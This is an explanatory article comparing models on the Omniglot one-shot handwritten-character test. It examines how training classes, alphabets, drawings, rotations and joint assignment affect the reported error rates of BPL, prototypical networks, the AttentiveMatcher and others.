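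That figure is only an illustration, because people may make mistakes for different reasons. A mixed draw would prevent many of their 18 errors if most were confusions between similar letters, but it would make little difference if most were careless clicks.

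## How do the numbers of training classes and drawings change the result?

Neural networks usually make far fewer errors on Omniglot when they train on more characters, while BPL does about as well with five background alphabets as with 30. The size of the training set therefore affects which model looks better, and by how much. Papers often give that size as a single number, such as "964 classes", but two training sets can differ in several ways:

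- the number of classes, which includes any rotated copies that count as new characters
- the number of alphabets those classes come from
- the number of drawings of each character, which is 20 in the full dataset
- the use of deformed copies, which are slightly altered drawings that keep their original label
- the information that comes with each drawing, such as the pen recordings that BPL learns from

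The table shows the training sets that researchers use most.

| Training set | Alphabets | Classes | Different drawings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Minimal background set 1 | 5 | 136 | 2,720 |
| Minimal background set 2 | 5 | 156 | 3,120 |
| Background set | 30 | 964 | 19,280 |
| Background set with rotations | 30 | 3,856 (964 × 4) | 19,280 |
| 1,200 characters with rotations | 38 | 4,800 (1,200 × 4) | 24,000 |

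Rotating the images multiplies the number of classes by four but adds no new drawings. The background set grows to 77,120 images, three quarters of which are rotated copies of the rest. For the last row, Lake and colleagues give 40 alphabets in their 2019 progress report, but the list Snell released covers 37 whole alphabets and most of Gurmukhi.

### How did a prototypical network do on the original test?

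By 2019, prototypical networks had a well-known error rate of 4.0% on the between-alphabet test, after training on 4,800 classes. This was close to BPL's 3.3%, but BPL's score came from the original within-alphabet task. Lake and colleagues adapted the network's published code to work within alphabets and retrained it for that task.

| Training classes | Candidates in the test | Error rate |
|---|---|---|
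| 136 (five alphabets) | One alphabet | 30.8% |
| 156 (five alphabets) | One alphabet | 29.3% |
| 964 | One alphabet | 13.7% |
| 3,856 | One alphabet | 6.0% |
| 4,800 (Snell and colleagues' result) | Mixed alphabets | 4.0% |

In 400 trials, an error rate of 13.7% is about 55 errors and 6.0% is 24, while BPL made 13. When the network was trained on the same 964 characters as BPL, without rotations, it made about four times as many errors.

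A footnote in the progress report lists some changes in the training procedure that make the table harder to interpret. Each training problem had 20 characters without rotations and 60 with them, which is the default in the code. No Omniglot alphabet has 60 letters, so 60-way problems within one alphabet are possible only when rotations add classes. Snell and colleagues had already found that larger training problems improve the network, so the fall from 13.7% to 6.0% may not be due to the extra classes alone.

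Lake and colleagues also left out any background alphabet that was too small to fill a training problem. Blackfoot, Inuktitut, Ojibwe and Tagalog have between 14 and 17 characters each in Omniglot, so the network with "964 classes" can have trained on at most 903 of them, from 26 alphabets. With rotations, an alphabet needs only 15 characters to supply 60 classes, so Inuktitut and Tagalog became usable again. Tagalog is in the second minimal set. Without it, that set has four alphabets and 139 classes, almost the same number of classes as the first set.

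The stopping rule also differed between runs. Most runs ended when accuracy on validation characters stopped improving. This guards against overfitting, where a network learns its training characters so closely that it gets worse at new ones. The two networks trained on five alphabets instead ran for a fixed 200 epochs (rounds of training), presumably because five alphabets leave few characters for validation. These networks were the most at risk of overfitting, so some of their 30% error rate may come from training for too long.

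### How much of the improvement came from extra classes?

The error rate fell by 9.7 percentage points, from 13.7% for the network with 964 classes to 4.0% for the original between-alphabet result. Adding rotations on the original task accounts for 7.7 of those points. If the trials are independent, the margin of error for that step is about ±4 points, so chance cannot explain it, but the true gain could be anywhere between 4 and 12 points. The larger training problems and the two additional alphabets contributed along with the extra classes.

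Three changes coincided with the last two-point drop in error, from 6.0% to 4.0%. The candidates came from many alphabets instead of one, the network had 236 more characters to learn from, and the test characters were different. *Gaussian Prototypical Networks for Few-Shot Learning on Omniglot* (Fort, 2017) trained a prototypical network of nearly the same design on the official background set with rotations, or 3,856 classes, and tested it on mixed alphabets. The error rate was 4.4%. Taken at face value, this suggests that the switch to mixed alphabets accounts for about 1.6 points of the drop and the additional characters for only 0.4.

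Differences this small are unreliable. When Fort trained the network with five support images per class instead of one, its one-shot error rate rose to 5.7%. A larger network lowered the rate to 3.0%. Each of these choices changed the result by more than a percentage point, even though the training characters stayed the same. The 6.0% is also imprecise because it is based on 24 errors. Wilson's method gives a range of 4.1% to 8.8%, which includes Fort's 4.4%.

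The split also depends on which change is made first. Neither Lake and colleagues nor Fort reports a prototypical network that trained on 964 unrotated classes and then took the between-alphabet test. If such a network had an error rate of 8%, changing the test first would account for 5.7 of the 9.7 points, and everything else, including the extra classes, would account for 4.0. The 7.7 points are the gain from rotations on the within-alphabet test, where there were more errors to remove.

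Extra classes probably still help a great deal on the original task. When Polis and Ilin added rotations to the five alphabets used to train their network, keeping the procedure otherwise similar, its error rate fell from 21% to 4.9%. *Concept Learning through Deep Reinforcement Learning with Memory-Augmented Neural Networks*, a 2018 paper on another type of network, also reports that rotations markedly reduced overfitting compared with the original data.

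### Which models get worse with five alphabets?

In 2015, Lake and colleagues retrained BPL and their convolutional network on each minimal background set. Together with the 2019 results, this gives three models trained on the same sets of characters without rotations.

| Model | 30 alphabets | Minimal set 1 | Minimal set 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| BPL | 3.3% | 4.3% | 4.0% |
| Convolutional network | 13.5% | 24.0% | 22.3% |
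| Prototypical network | 13.7% | 30.8% | 29.3% |

The two networks perform about equally well with 30 training alphabets, but with five, the prototypical network makes 27 or 28 more errors in 400 trials than the convolutional one. BPL's lead over the prototypical network is about 26 percentage points with five alphabets, 10 with 30, and less than 3 if the network's training includes rotated classes. A paper could report any of these leads as "the gap between BPL and meta-learning".

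The comparison between the two networks is not quite even. When Lake and colleagues retrained the convolutional network on five alphabets, they used a smaller version because it did best on the one-shot task. Its first two layers had 30 and 75 filters instead of 120 and 300, and its last hidden layer had 750 units instead of 3,000. A smaller network has less capacity to memorise its training characters. Lake and colleagues mention no such adjustment for the prototypical network, so its steeper decline may be due as much to its size and fixed training time as to meta-learning.

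No formal result exists for the Siamese network trained on five alphabets. According to the 2015 supplement, one author tried this informally and thought the network might make up to twice as many errors, which would be an error rate of up to about 16%.

BPL went from 13 errors to 17 with the first minimal set and 16 with the second. Changes of three or four errors could easily be chance, so the data are compatible with either no decline in accuracy or a decline of two or three percentage points. BPL relearned most of its components, including its primitives and its estimates of how drawings vary, from the smaller sets. It kept the two ink settings from the larger set, but these describe the thickness and spread of a pen line and probably made little difference.

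Lake and colleagues concluded that BPL's structure "allows it to take nearly full advantage" of limited training. A less flattering interpretation is that BPL has little left to learn. When they removed its learned preferences about shapes, positions and relations, it made only 14 errors with all 30 alphabets for training. If those preferences hardly affect classification, even a poor estimate of them will do, so five alphabets are enough. BPL does need a sensible estimate of how much people's drawings vary, but 136 characters with 20 drawings each should be plenty for that.

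Both descriptions fit the results. A model that starts with the right assumptions needs less data, and Lake and colleagues themselves attribute BPL's efficiency to its strong assumptions. So its nearly flat error rate is mostly evidence about those assumptions, and the networks' steep decline shows how much of the same knowledge they have to learn from examples.

### Do more classes help, or more alphabets?

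Going from five alphabets to 30 increases both the number of scripts and the number of characters by a factor of six or seven. Separating their effects requires changing one while keeping the other the same. Xu and colleagues came close in their experiments with Local Contrast Learning, because they also built two tiny training sets, one with the first character of every background alphabet and one with the first two. These sets have only 30 and 60 characters but still cover 30 scripts.

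Xu and colleagues' network combines the test image and one candidate as two channels of a single image, instead of embedding each separately. It converts this pair into 64 numbers that describe how the two drawings differ. It does this for all 20 candidates, then a final layer compares the results and picks one candidate. They argue that working with pairs makes memorising harder, because 1,000 training images supply 999,000 ordered pairs but only 1,000 single inputs.

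They tested the network on the original 400 trials. For comparison, they trained their own version of a Matching Network on the four smaller sets. The table gives error rates, rounded to one decimal place.

| Characters | Alphabets | Local Contrast Learning | Matching Network |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | 30 | 7.2% | 80.1% |
| 60 | 30 | 2.0% | 62.4% |
| 136 | 5 | 1.4% | 52.5% |
| 156 | 5 | 0.8% | 52.7% |
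| 964 | 30 | 1.1% | – |

The first two rows are the cleanest comparison because the number of characters doubles while the number of alphabets stays at 30. Both networks improve by much more than chance would explain, so more classes clearly help even without new scripts, at least when a network starts with very few classes.

When the training set grows from 60 characters to 136, the number of alphabets falls from 30 to five. The Matching Network's error rate still fell by ten points, so for that network, having more than twice as many classes outweighed having a sixth as many alphabets. Local Contrast Learning went from about eight errors to about five, which is too small a change to interpret. The variety of alphabets may still matter, since 136 characters from 30 alphabets might have given even better results.

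The two kinds of training set also produce different training problems. If a program picks 20 characters at random from the set of 60, each character will usually be the only one from its alphabet, because the set has only two characters from each alphabet. If the program picks from the set of 136 characters, which come from five alphabets, each character will appear with about four others from its own alphabet on average. The larger set therefore gives a network more practice at telling similar letters apart, which the within-alphabet test requires.

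Xu and colleagues enlarged all these sets with rotated copies. If they counted each rotation as a new class, the smallest set actually had 120 classes and the next had 240. Their network therefore may not have learned from "60 classes" in the same sense that BPL learned from 964, though it did learn from only 1,200 different drawings.

Their Matching Network looks surprisingly weak. It had a 52.5% error rate on the first minimal set without rotations, while the closely related prototypical network had 30.8%. The distance measure, training on mixed alphabets, or less careful tuning could explain some of the difference. The baseline is still useful for comparing training sets, but it doesn't reliably show how well networks of this kind can do with five alphabets.

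Xu and colleagues ran a similar experiment on handwritten Chinese, where every character belongs to one script, so the number of scripts could not have affected the results. The training sets had 60, 200 or 3,155 characters with 20 drawings each, and no rotations. Local Contrast Learning's 20-way error rate fell from 10.2% to 3.7% and then to 2.7%. The Matching Network's fell from 30.2% to 18.3% and then to 14.2%. Most of the improvement came from the first increase, which roughly tripled the number of characters, even though the second multiplied it by almost 16.

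Xu and colleagues also compared networks tested on characters from their training alphabets with networks tested on new alphabets. With 60 training characters, the 20-way error rate was 3.2% for familiar alphabets and 4.1% for new ones. With 156, the rates were 2.0% and 3.0%. The researchers concluded that new alphabets are harder, which is plausible, but the two groups also had different test characters.

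Those results also give a reason not to read too much into one trained network. After training on 60 characters, accuracy on new scripts was 95.4% in the five-way test but 95.9% in the harder 20-way test. The network's final layer works with a fixed number of candidates, so the two scores must come from separately trained networks. The five-way network probably trained less successfully. Repeating the test 100 times, as Xu and colleagues did, does not reveal how much accuracy varies between separately trained networks.

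### Do more drawings of each character help?

Very few experiments change the number of drawings while holding the classes fixed. Nearly all the results above use 20 drawings of each training character, or 18 for the 2015 convolutional network.

The number of drawings per character may matter because a network that learns to match characters needs pairs of drawings of the same class. Twenty drawings make 190 such pairs (20 × 19 / 2), but ten make only 45. Halving the drawings of each character therefore removes about three quarters of the matching pairs, while halving the number of characters removes half. But the 190 pairs overlap, since each drawing appears in 19 of them, and the last ten drawings of a character may add little that the first ten did not show.

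Hlynsson and colleagues came closest to properly testing the effects of the numbers of training classes (characters) and drawings. They trained networks on four or 16 drawings per character. In one series of experiments, they used eight alphabets and varied the number of characters from each between four and 12. In the other, they used eight characters per alphabet and varied the number of alphabets. The training sets ranged from 128 to 1,536 drawings. They then gave the networks 16-way one-shot tests, some of them on characters from new alphabets. This design could have separated the effects of drawings, characters and alphabets, but the published accuracies are averaged over the two numbers of drawings, and the discussion is mainly about which type of network did better.

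In the same paper, a small convolutional network trained on MNIST was 72.4% accurate with five training images of each digit, 80.4% with ten, 90.3% with 50 and 98.7% with 6,000. But the network was tested on the same classes it had trained on. In one-shot classification the test classes are new, so extra drawings of Greek letters can help with a Mongolian letter only indirectly, by teaching the network how handwriting varies.

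Several papers change the number of drawings in each training problem. This differs from the number of drawings available for each letter, because a program can use five drawings of a letter at a time and still work through all 20 over many training problems. *Provable Guarantees for Gradient-Based Meta-Learning* (2019) reports that Reptile, a meta-learning method related to MAML, was considerably more accurate and needed fewer training rounds when each training problem had more examples.

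The best number of labelled examples per training problem depends on the method. *On Data Efficiency of Meta-learning* (2021) describes an experiment in which a fixed total of 300,000 labels could be divided into many small training problems or fewer large ones. This choice affected the accuracy of MAML and Reptile in visibly different ways. In another experiment, MAML and prototypical networks performed almost identically with unlimited training problems. When the number of problems was limited, MAML did better with one support image per class, and prototypical networks did better with five. These experiments don't show how a model's results on the 400 original trials would change if Omniglot had ten or 100 drawings of each character.

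The Chinese data would be good for testing the effect of the number of drawings, because they include 300 images of each character. Xu and colleagues used only the first 20 so that the experiment would resemble Omniglot.

Adding information to each drawing can also enlarge a training set without adding classes, but it doesn't always help. Polis and Ilin trained a version of their network on points from the pen recordings instead of images. With 964 classes, it was 85.5% accurate, compared with 97.5% for the image version. They suspect the image version did better because its convolutional layers made it less sensitive to a character's position on the page. BPL benefits from pen recordings because it is designed to use them.

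### Are rotated classes less fair than deformed images?

Researchers make new training images from old ones in two ways. Image deformation alters a drawing but keeps its label, so a model learns which differences to ignore. The hierarchical deep model in the 2015 comparison, for example, learned from copies that Lake and colleagues had shifted by up to three pixels, turned by up to five degrees and rescaled by up to 10%. Class augmentation rotates a drawing and gives it a new label, so the model has more characters to tell apart.

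Lake and colleagues consider deformed images more acceptable than rotated classes in a comparison with people. Human vision copes with small changes in position, size and angle, so deformed images can arguably stand in for an ability people already have. Rotated classes make the training set even less like human experience. A set of 3,856 classes would fill about 120 alphabets of average size.

This is a good objection if the aim is to copy a person's experience, but a weaker one if the aim is to find out how much a model can learn from a given set of drawings. Rotated classes require no new data, since they are made from the same 964 characters. They add a researcher's knowledge that turning a character on its side usually makes it a different character. Deformed images likewise add the knowledge that a slight tilt does not matter. BPL's designers also built in knowledge, namely that characters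 consist of strokes. It is hard to see why a comparison should allow this but forbid the rotations, unless people know about strokes but don't know that rotation usually changes a character.

People probably do have some of the second kind by the time they can read. In the Inuktitut script, which is in the background set, the same pointed shape stands for "pi", "pu" or "pa" depending on which way it points. Readers of the Latin alphabet have to tell "n" from "u". Orientation does not change what most other objects are, so a cup lying on its side is still a cup. Learners therefore have to discover that orientation matters for letters, while a network trained with rotated characters as separate classes has that distinction built into its labels.

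*Task Augmentation by Rotating for Meta-Learning* (2020) argues that handwritten characters can be rotated to create new classes because a rotated character may resemble a real one that is missing from the training set. It adds that whether to treat a rotated image as a new class depends on how similar it is to the original. For other kinds of image, where rotated versions rarely occur in the original data, it proposes giving the new classes less weight.

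Even in Omniglot, some of the new labels are wrong. Fort notes that a rotated "O" still looks like an "O". An upside-down "n" becomes a separate class from "u", although the two may look the same. In the original test, such cases occur only during training, so they can interfere with learning without making any test trial impossible.

*Meta-Learning via Feature-Label Memory Network* (2017) reports results for both methods on one network, which labels drawings one after another and receives the correct answer after each. With rotated characters added as new classes, the network was 85.6% accurate on the second drawing of a character. With small shifts and rotations of up to about 11 degrees, and no new classes, it was 86.5% accurate. By the tenth drawing, the figures were 94.1% and 94.4%. The two methods therefore seem about equally useful for this network, but the test characters were augmented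 as well, so the two versions did not take the same test, as a direct comparison would require.

Attentive recurrent comparators appear to have needed training with both rotated classes and deformed images to reach their 1.5% error rate. Lake and colleagues report this from correspondence with one of the developers. Their report supports the view that rotations matter in practice. Whether rotations are fair in a comparison with people depends on what those people have learned.

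### What have people learned before the test?

Other parts of people's experience may matter more than the number of alphabets they know. Someone who reads only English knows one alphabet, but has learned its capital and lower-case letters, as well as digits, punctuation marks, arrows, road signs and company logos. They have seen many of these at an angle or partly hidden, and have drawn quite a few. All of this could help with an unfamiliar character.

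General visual experience matters too. Hlynsson and colleagues give the example of a person who can recognise an Atlantic puffin after seeing one picture. The person can remember it as a small black-and-white bird with orange feet and a colourful beak because they already know about birds, feet and beaks, whereas an untrained network starts with pixel values. Similarly, a participant in the 2015 experiment could describe a new character as "a hook with two dots" before seeing the candidates.

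The 4.5% error rate came from Mechanical Turk workers, although Lake and colleagues compare BPL's efficiency to that of children, who can learn from very limited experience. A child who knows one alphabet might do as well on the 20-way test as an adult who has been reading for decades, or might do much worse. The experiment did not test children, so it cannot show how much background experience a 4.5% error rate requires.

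This uncertainty makes it difficult to call any training set too large. Most people have seen fewer than 3,856 kinds of character, but a network trained on that many classes gets only 20 drawings of each and no other experience. BPL was trained on fewer classes, and its designers built in some of what people learn elsewhere. Class counts can make a comparison between two models fair, but not one between a model and a person, because nobody has an equivalent figure for people.

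### Which alphabets did the Siamese network use?

The Siamese network's 8.0% error rate and BPL's 3.3% did not come from the same training data, although they are often presented as if they did. According to the 2015 supplement by Lake and colleagues, the network learned from the 30 background alphabets, but its developers also used ten further alphabets for validation. An automatic search tried different designs and settings and kept those that did best on one-shot problems from these ten. Since Omniglot has only 50 alphabets, the ten must come from the official evaluation set, and they are presumably the ones that the 400 trials do not use.

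The developers did not train the network's weights on the validation alphabets, so the advantage is probably modest. But they could check their choices on scripts that were new to the network without giving up any of the 30. Polis and Ilin used ten non-test alphabets in the same way to decide when to stop training. Under the dataset's rules, developers should choose settings using only the background set, so neither result strictly follows them.

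The Siamese network's training set also included copies of drawings with affine distortions, which shift, stretch, turn or slant a whole drawing. The supplement describes these copies as additional training examples, which suggests that each kept its original label. But the 2019 table lists the network under 3,856 classes, the heading for rotated characters. If the supplement is right, the network had 964 classes and many distorted images, which puts it between the table's two categories. Its lead over the convolutional network could come from its training on pairs, the distortions, the higher resolution of its images or the better search for settings.

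### What should a fair comparison control?

Researchers could answer most of these questions with the existing data. The models would need to take the same 400 trials, under the same scoring rule, after training on published lists of characters. The other controls concern the training:

- Choose all settings, including when to stop, with alphabets from the background set. Give each model a similar amount of tuning, and keep the size of the training problems the same when the number of classes changes.
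- Test every model at several sizes of background set. One score at 964 classes cannot show whether a model is still improving or reached its best result with far fewer.
- Separate classes from alphabets by training on 120 characters from five alphabets (24 from each) and on 120 from all 30 (four from each).
- Separate classes from drawings by comparing 136 characters with 20 drawings each and 544 characters with five each. Both sets have 2,720 drawings.
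- Report results with and without rotated classes, and with and without deformed images, so that readers can see what each contributes.
- Train BPL without pen recordings, or give the recordings to a network that can use them.
- Repeat the training with different random selections of characters, because two overlapping minimal sets are not enough to show how much the result depends on which five alphabets a model gets.

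Researchers cannot retrain people on a chosen set of alphabets, but they could ask participants which scripts they read and compare the error rates of people who read one script with those of people who read three or four. With a human error rate near 4.5%, detecting a difference of one or two percentage points would take several thousand trials in each group. If there were no difference, the number of alphabets a person knows would be a poor measure of the prior knowledge they use in the test.

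## Has any model matched people or BPL under the original conditions?

One neural network, the AttentiveMatcher, has matched both, though its developers departed slightly from one of the rules. In 2021 it made 10 errors in the original 400 trials, compared with 13 for BPL and 18 for people. But it did far worse than BPL when trained on only five alphabets.

To repeat the 2015 comparison, a model must meet these conditions:

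- It takes the 400 within-alphabet trials.
- It learns from the 964 characters of the background set, using their images, their pen recordings or both.
- It does not count rotated characters as extra classes.
- It judges each test image alone, without using the other test images.

In their 2019 progress report, Lake and colleagues found no neural network that had matched human accuracy under the original conditions. The best was the recursive cortical network, with an error rate of 7.3%, or 29 errors. The AI company Vicarious based its design partly on the brain's visual cortex. Like BPL, it is a generative model, so it recognises an image by working out what could have produced it. It does this by message passing, in which neighbouring parts of the model exchange estimates until they settle on one interpretation. *Explaining Visual Cortex Phenomena using Recursive Cortical Network* reports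 that the same process can separate an object from its surroundings, and that the model broke text-based CAPTCHAs, the distorted letters that websites use to keep programs out.

A gap as large as the 11 errors between this network and people would arise by chance about 10% of the time. BPL's lead of 16 errors over the network is harder to attribute to chance. Lake and colleagues noticed that the new examples the network draws of a character vary too little. If the network also allows too little variation when it classifies, it would reject some correct matches, as the 2013 version of BPL with rigid strokes did, but nobody seems to have tested whether this happens.

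The 2019 table leaves out the network by Xu and colleagues, which was trained with rotated copies and had made about four errors on the same trials a year earlier. The 2019 conclusion therefore depended heavily on the rule against rotations.

Most of these networks also get help from labels, which tell them during training which drawings show the same character. Kowadlo and colleagues did without labels in a model based on the hippocampus, a brain region involved in memory. One component learned common visual features from the background alphabets. A second memorised the 20 support images and retrieved the closest one for each test image. The feature component alone had an error rate of 28.4%, and adding the memory reduced it to 13.6%, averaged over ten random starting points. That is almost the same as the error rate of the 2015 convolutional network, which was trained with labels. The model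 received all 20 test images of a run together but matched each one separately.

### A version of BPL with neural networks inside

Feinman and Lake (2020), in *Learning Task-General Representations with Generative Neuro-Symbolic Modeling*, kept BPL's division into a plan, pen movements and an image, but used neural networks for much of what BPL's designers had specified by hand. Their model draws a character one stroke at a time. One network uses the current canvas to generate a starting point for the next stroke, another generates the stroke's path point by point, and a third determines whether the character is finished. After each stroke, an ordinary drawing program adds the ink to the canvas, so the networks' input includes the strokes already drawn.

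BPL can draw a T using a built-in relation that makes the stem start along the bar. The newer model has no such relation. Its location network, trained on the pen recordings of the background characters, takes the canvas, with the bar already drawn, as input and can give a high probability to starting points near the middle of the bar.

Feinman and Lake's model scores matches much as BPL does. It made 23 errors (5.7%). They note that BPL did better "with significantly more hand-design". Their own model still has a good deal of hand-design, including the strokes, the drawing program and the scoring rule.

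Feinman and Lake attribute BPL's lower error rate to its relations between strokes, which hold the parts of a character together during refitting. The 2015 lesion tests do not support this much, because BPL made only one more error without the relations that attach strokes to one another. They also point out that their model cannot change the number of strokes when it refits a drawing, which causes trouble if one person draws a character in one stroke and another uses two, but BPL has the same limitation. Part of the gap may be luck, since chance would produce a difference of ten or more errors about 9% of the time.

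According to Feinman and Lake, the model also beat every other model with "the same background training" except BPL. The recursive cortical network and the prototypical network had learned from the same characters, but only from images, without pen recordings. The model made six fewer errors than the recursive cortical network. It can also divide a character into strokes and invent new characters, which most networks with lower error rates cannot do, and classification was not its main aim.

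### How does the AttentiveMatcher compare two images?

A prototypical network converts each image into a list of numbers before comparing them. The AttentiveMatcher, by Polis and Ilin, instead keeps the parts of each image separate and compares them with one another. It learns only from images and has no built-in representation of strokes.

It starts by shrinking both drawings to 64 by 64 pixels. A small convolutional network turns each one into a grid of 16 by 16 patches, with 128 numbers describing each patch. The model then combines information across patches using attention, the mechanism used in transformers. For each patch, it assigns a weight to every patch that attention can draw on, takes a weighted average of their descriptions, and uses the result to update that patch's description.

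Self-attention updates each patch's representation using other patches in the same image. For a patch at the top of a T's stem, this can add the fact that the stem touches a horizontal bar. Cross-attention uses patches from the other image, so the same patch can be matched with a similar join there. The network applies both steps twice, then combines all 512 patches into a score between 0 and 1, its estimate of the probability that the two drawings show the same character.

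Polis and Ilin trained the network on pairs of drawings labeled "same" or "different". The background set supplies about 183,000 pairs of the same character and far more pairs of different ones. In the test, the network compares each test image with all 20 candidates and picks the one with the highest score. Polis and Ilin found from the cross-attention weights that the network was matching corresponding strokes, even in drawings with quite different proportions.

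The network made ten errors, an error rate of 2.5%. The prototypical network trained on the same 964 characters but made about 55 errors. This gap is far too large to be chance, though the two networks also differed in image size and training procedure. The network's lead of three errors over BPL means little, and even its lead of eight over people would arise by chance about 12% of the time. The result does show that a network can match both people and BPL without strokes or pen recordings. In 2019 Lake and colleagues wrote that they had yet to see deep learning reach human-level performance without explicit causal and compositional structure. This network is a good counterexample for classification with 30 background alphabets.

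However, Polis and Ilin used ten evaluation alphabets to decide when to stop training. The rules require setting aside background alphabets for this, which would have left fewer for training. The effect may have been small, but only three more errors would bring the network level with BPL, and eight would bring it level with people. Polis and Ilin also do not report how much the score varies between training runs. Training the network several times, with a few background alphabets held back, would show whether the result holds.

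With five background alphabets, the network's error rate rose to 21%, only slightly lower than the 2015 convolutional network's. BPL's error rate in that condition is still much lower than that of any network trained without rotated classes.

### How did joint assignment remove every error?

Polis and Ilin also reported 100% accuracy for the same network, with no further training, when they used joint assignment. This method labels all 20 test images of a run together and gives each one a different character.

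Suppose a run has only three characters. The table gives a made-up score for each pair of drawings. The correct pairs are test image 1 with A, 2 with B and 3 with C.

| | Support A | Support B | Support C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Test image 1 | 0.90 | 0.20 | 0.10 |
| Test image 2 | 0.80 | 0.70 | 0.10 |
| Test image 3 | 0.10 | 0.30 | 0.90 |

If the program classifies each row separately, it chooses A for image 1, A for image 2 and C for image 3, which is wrong for image 2. Joint assignment gives A to only one image and chooses the set of pairs with the highest total. The correct pairs total 0.90 + 0.70 + 0.90 = 2.50. Giving A to image 2 and B to image 1 totals only 0.80 + 0.20 + 0.90 = 1.90, and the other four arrangements score even lower. Joint assignment corrects the error because image 1 scores much higher with A than with B or C.

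Twenty characters can be arranged in about 2.4 billion billion ways. Polis and Ilin used the Hungarian algorithm, a standard method that finds the best arrangement without trying them all.

Joint assignment can also add errors. If the score for image 1 and B were 0.85 instead of 0.20, separate decisions would still get image 1 right and image 2 wrong. But swapping their labels would give a total of 2.55, higher than 2.50, so joint assignment would get both wrong. Joint assignment can never make exactly one error in a run, because if one image is given another's label, that other image must also be labeled wrongly.

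| Training set | Each image judged alone | Joint assignment |
|---|---|---|
| 30 alphabets | 2.5% errors | 0% |
| 30 alphabets with rotations | 1.75% | 0.5% |
| Five alphabets | 21% | 18.6% |
| Five alphabets with rotations | 4.9% | 1.5% |

The 0.5% in the second row is two errors, or one swapped pair, in the whole test, so it is not evidence that rotations hurt. The gain with five alphabets and no rotations is surprisingly small. With about four errors in every run of 20, there are probably too many doubtful scores for the reliable ones to determine the remaining answers.

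The network gave the wrong candidate a higher score than the right one for ten of the 400 test images. The program reached perfect accuracy by correcting those answers using information about how the test was built.

People and BPL judged one image at a time, so they had no such help. To give people the same help, an experimenter would have to hand them all 40 drawings to pair up. They could then rule out characters they had already matched, and would also see how the second person tended to draw.

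BPL already calculates the scores that joint assignment needs, so using it would require no new training and might also remove many of BPL's 13 errors. Until someone tries this, the fair comparison is with the AttentiveMatcher's 2.5% error rate without joint assignment, not its 0%.

Joint assignment is reasonable for matching two complete copies of an alphabet. It would fail on a page of ordinary text, where some letters appear many times and others not at all.

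### Do attentive recurrent comparators meet the conditions?

Attentive recurrent comparators had reached a lower error rate, 1.5%, in 2017. Their training included rotated classes, so they do not meet the original conditions, but they may have been the first networks to do better than people on the within-alphabet task.

The idea comes from how a person might compare two unfamiliar drawings, by looking back and forth between them. A recurrent network, which carries a memory from one step to the next, alternates between glimpses of the two images. In the version that *Attentive Recurrent Comparators* analyses most closely, the network takes eight glimpses of each image. Every glimpse is a grid of four by four points, placed on an image of 32 by 32 pixels. After each glimpse, the network uses its memory to set the position and zoom of the next one.

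The distance between neighbouring points in the grid is

δ = (32/4) × (1 − |d|),

where d is a number between −1 and 1 that the network chooses. When d is 0, the points are eight pixels apart and the grid covers the whole image. As d approaches 1 or −1, the points move closer together and the network sees a small area in detail. It usually starts with a wide view, then works from left to right with a shrinking window. If it finds a loop in one drawing, it can check the same place in the other.

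More accurate versions of the comparator take their glimpses from the output of a convolutional network instead of the raw pixels. The developers compared one of these with several Siamese networks, which process each drawing separately and compare the results only at the end. When judging whether two drawings showed the same character, the best Siamese network was right 94.6% of the time and the comparator 96.1%. All these networks used similar convolutional layers and the same kinds of image deformation, so this difference is better evidence for comparing images early than is the gap between the AttentiveMatcher and the prototypical network.

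For one-shot classification, the simplest method gives each of the 20 pairs a similarity score and picks the highest. The 1.5% result comes from a method called "full context", which keeps a detailed description of each pair instead of reducing it to a score. Another recurrent network processes all 20 descriptions in both directions, and a softmax turns its output into 20 probabilities. If two candidates are both close matches, the network can take that into account before choosing.

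Polis and Ilin took this to be joint assignment and labeled their own joint-assignment results "full context". In the three-character example, the 2017 method would use all the scores in one row, while joint assignment also compares rows. A person also sees all 20 candidates at once, so comparing the candidates does not break the rule that each test image must be judged alone. The AttentiveMatcher's 100% and the comparators' 98.5% therefore come from different tasks, although they appear in the same table under the same label. The AttentiveMatcher result most comparable to the 98.5% is its 98.25% with rotated training classes and separate decisions, a difference of one error in 400.

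It is uncertain whether the comparators were tested on the original trials. The 2017 paper describes choosing an alphabet, 20 characters and two drawers at random, and does not mention the fixed set. Its three within-alphabet accuracies, 91.75%, 97.75% and 98.5%, each correspond to a whole number of errors in 400 trials. Only about 4% of percentages with two decimal places do, and two of the paper's three between-alphabet scores do not. The developers therefore probably used 400 trials, but they may have drawn new ones.

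The rotated classes are the larger problem, since the network seems to have needed them. There is no published score for training on the 964 characters alone, so we don't know whether the comparators would beat BPL under the original conditions.

### How well can a program do without any background characters?

Some methods use no background set. *Learning from One and Only One Shot* (Yu, Mineyev and colleagues, 2022) treats each drawing as if it were on a rubber sheet, called a distortable canvas. Two drawings are similar if bending and stretching one sheet a little makes its ink line up with the ink on the other. The program picks the support image that best matches the test image. It made 27 errors on the original 400 trials (6.75%), having seen only the characters in each trial.

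The distance between two drawings has two parts. Colour distortion measures how badly the ink matches after the sheet has changed shape:

colour distortion = Σ (a × M′(α(x)) + b − M(x))²

Here M(x) is the darkness of the first drawing at point x, and α(x) is the corresponding point on the second drawing, M′. The numbers a and b adjust the contrast. The sum covers every point on the pixel grid.

Canvas distortion measures how unevenly the sheet has stretched. The program joins neighbouring grid points with short lines and calculates how much longer or shorter each line has become. It then finds the largest difference between two neighbouring lines:

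canvas distortion = max |log(stretch of line 1) − log(stretch of line 2)|

If one line doubles in length, the difference is log 2, or about 0.69, when its neighbour stays the same and zero when its neighbour doubles too. Enlarging, moving or turning a whole character therefore adds no difference. Changing a T into a Γ produces a large one, because the part of the bar to the left of the stem has to shrink to almost nothing while the part to the right grows.

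For the Omniglot test, Yu and colleagues allow only a little canvas distortion and use the remaining colour distortion as the distance between two images. A crooked T should fit a straight one closely, while a Γ still has ink in the wrong places.

A program searching for the best distortion can easily get stuck on a poor one. For an image of 28 by 28 pixels, it must adjust 1,570 numbers, which are two coordinates for each point and two for contrast. Yu and colleagues start with very blurred images and let the program move only the four corners of the sheet, which leaves ten numbers. They then gradually sharpen the images and add more movable points. Because the program starts with an undistorted sheet and makes small changes, it probably seldom turns a character upside down, even though its distance measure does not penalize this.

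*A Theory of Human-Like Few-Shot Learning* (2023) describes a simpler method that compares strokes. A program divides each character into strokes in every way it can and fits a smooth curve to each stroke. It adjusts the two characters to have the same centre and cover the same area, then places equal numbers of points along the matching curves. The distance between two curves is the largest gap between corresponding points. The comparison rule uses nothing learned from other characters, and the method was 92.25% accurate, with 31 errors in 400.

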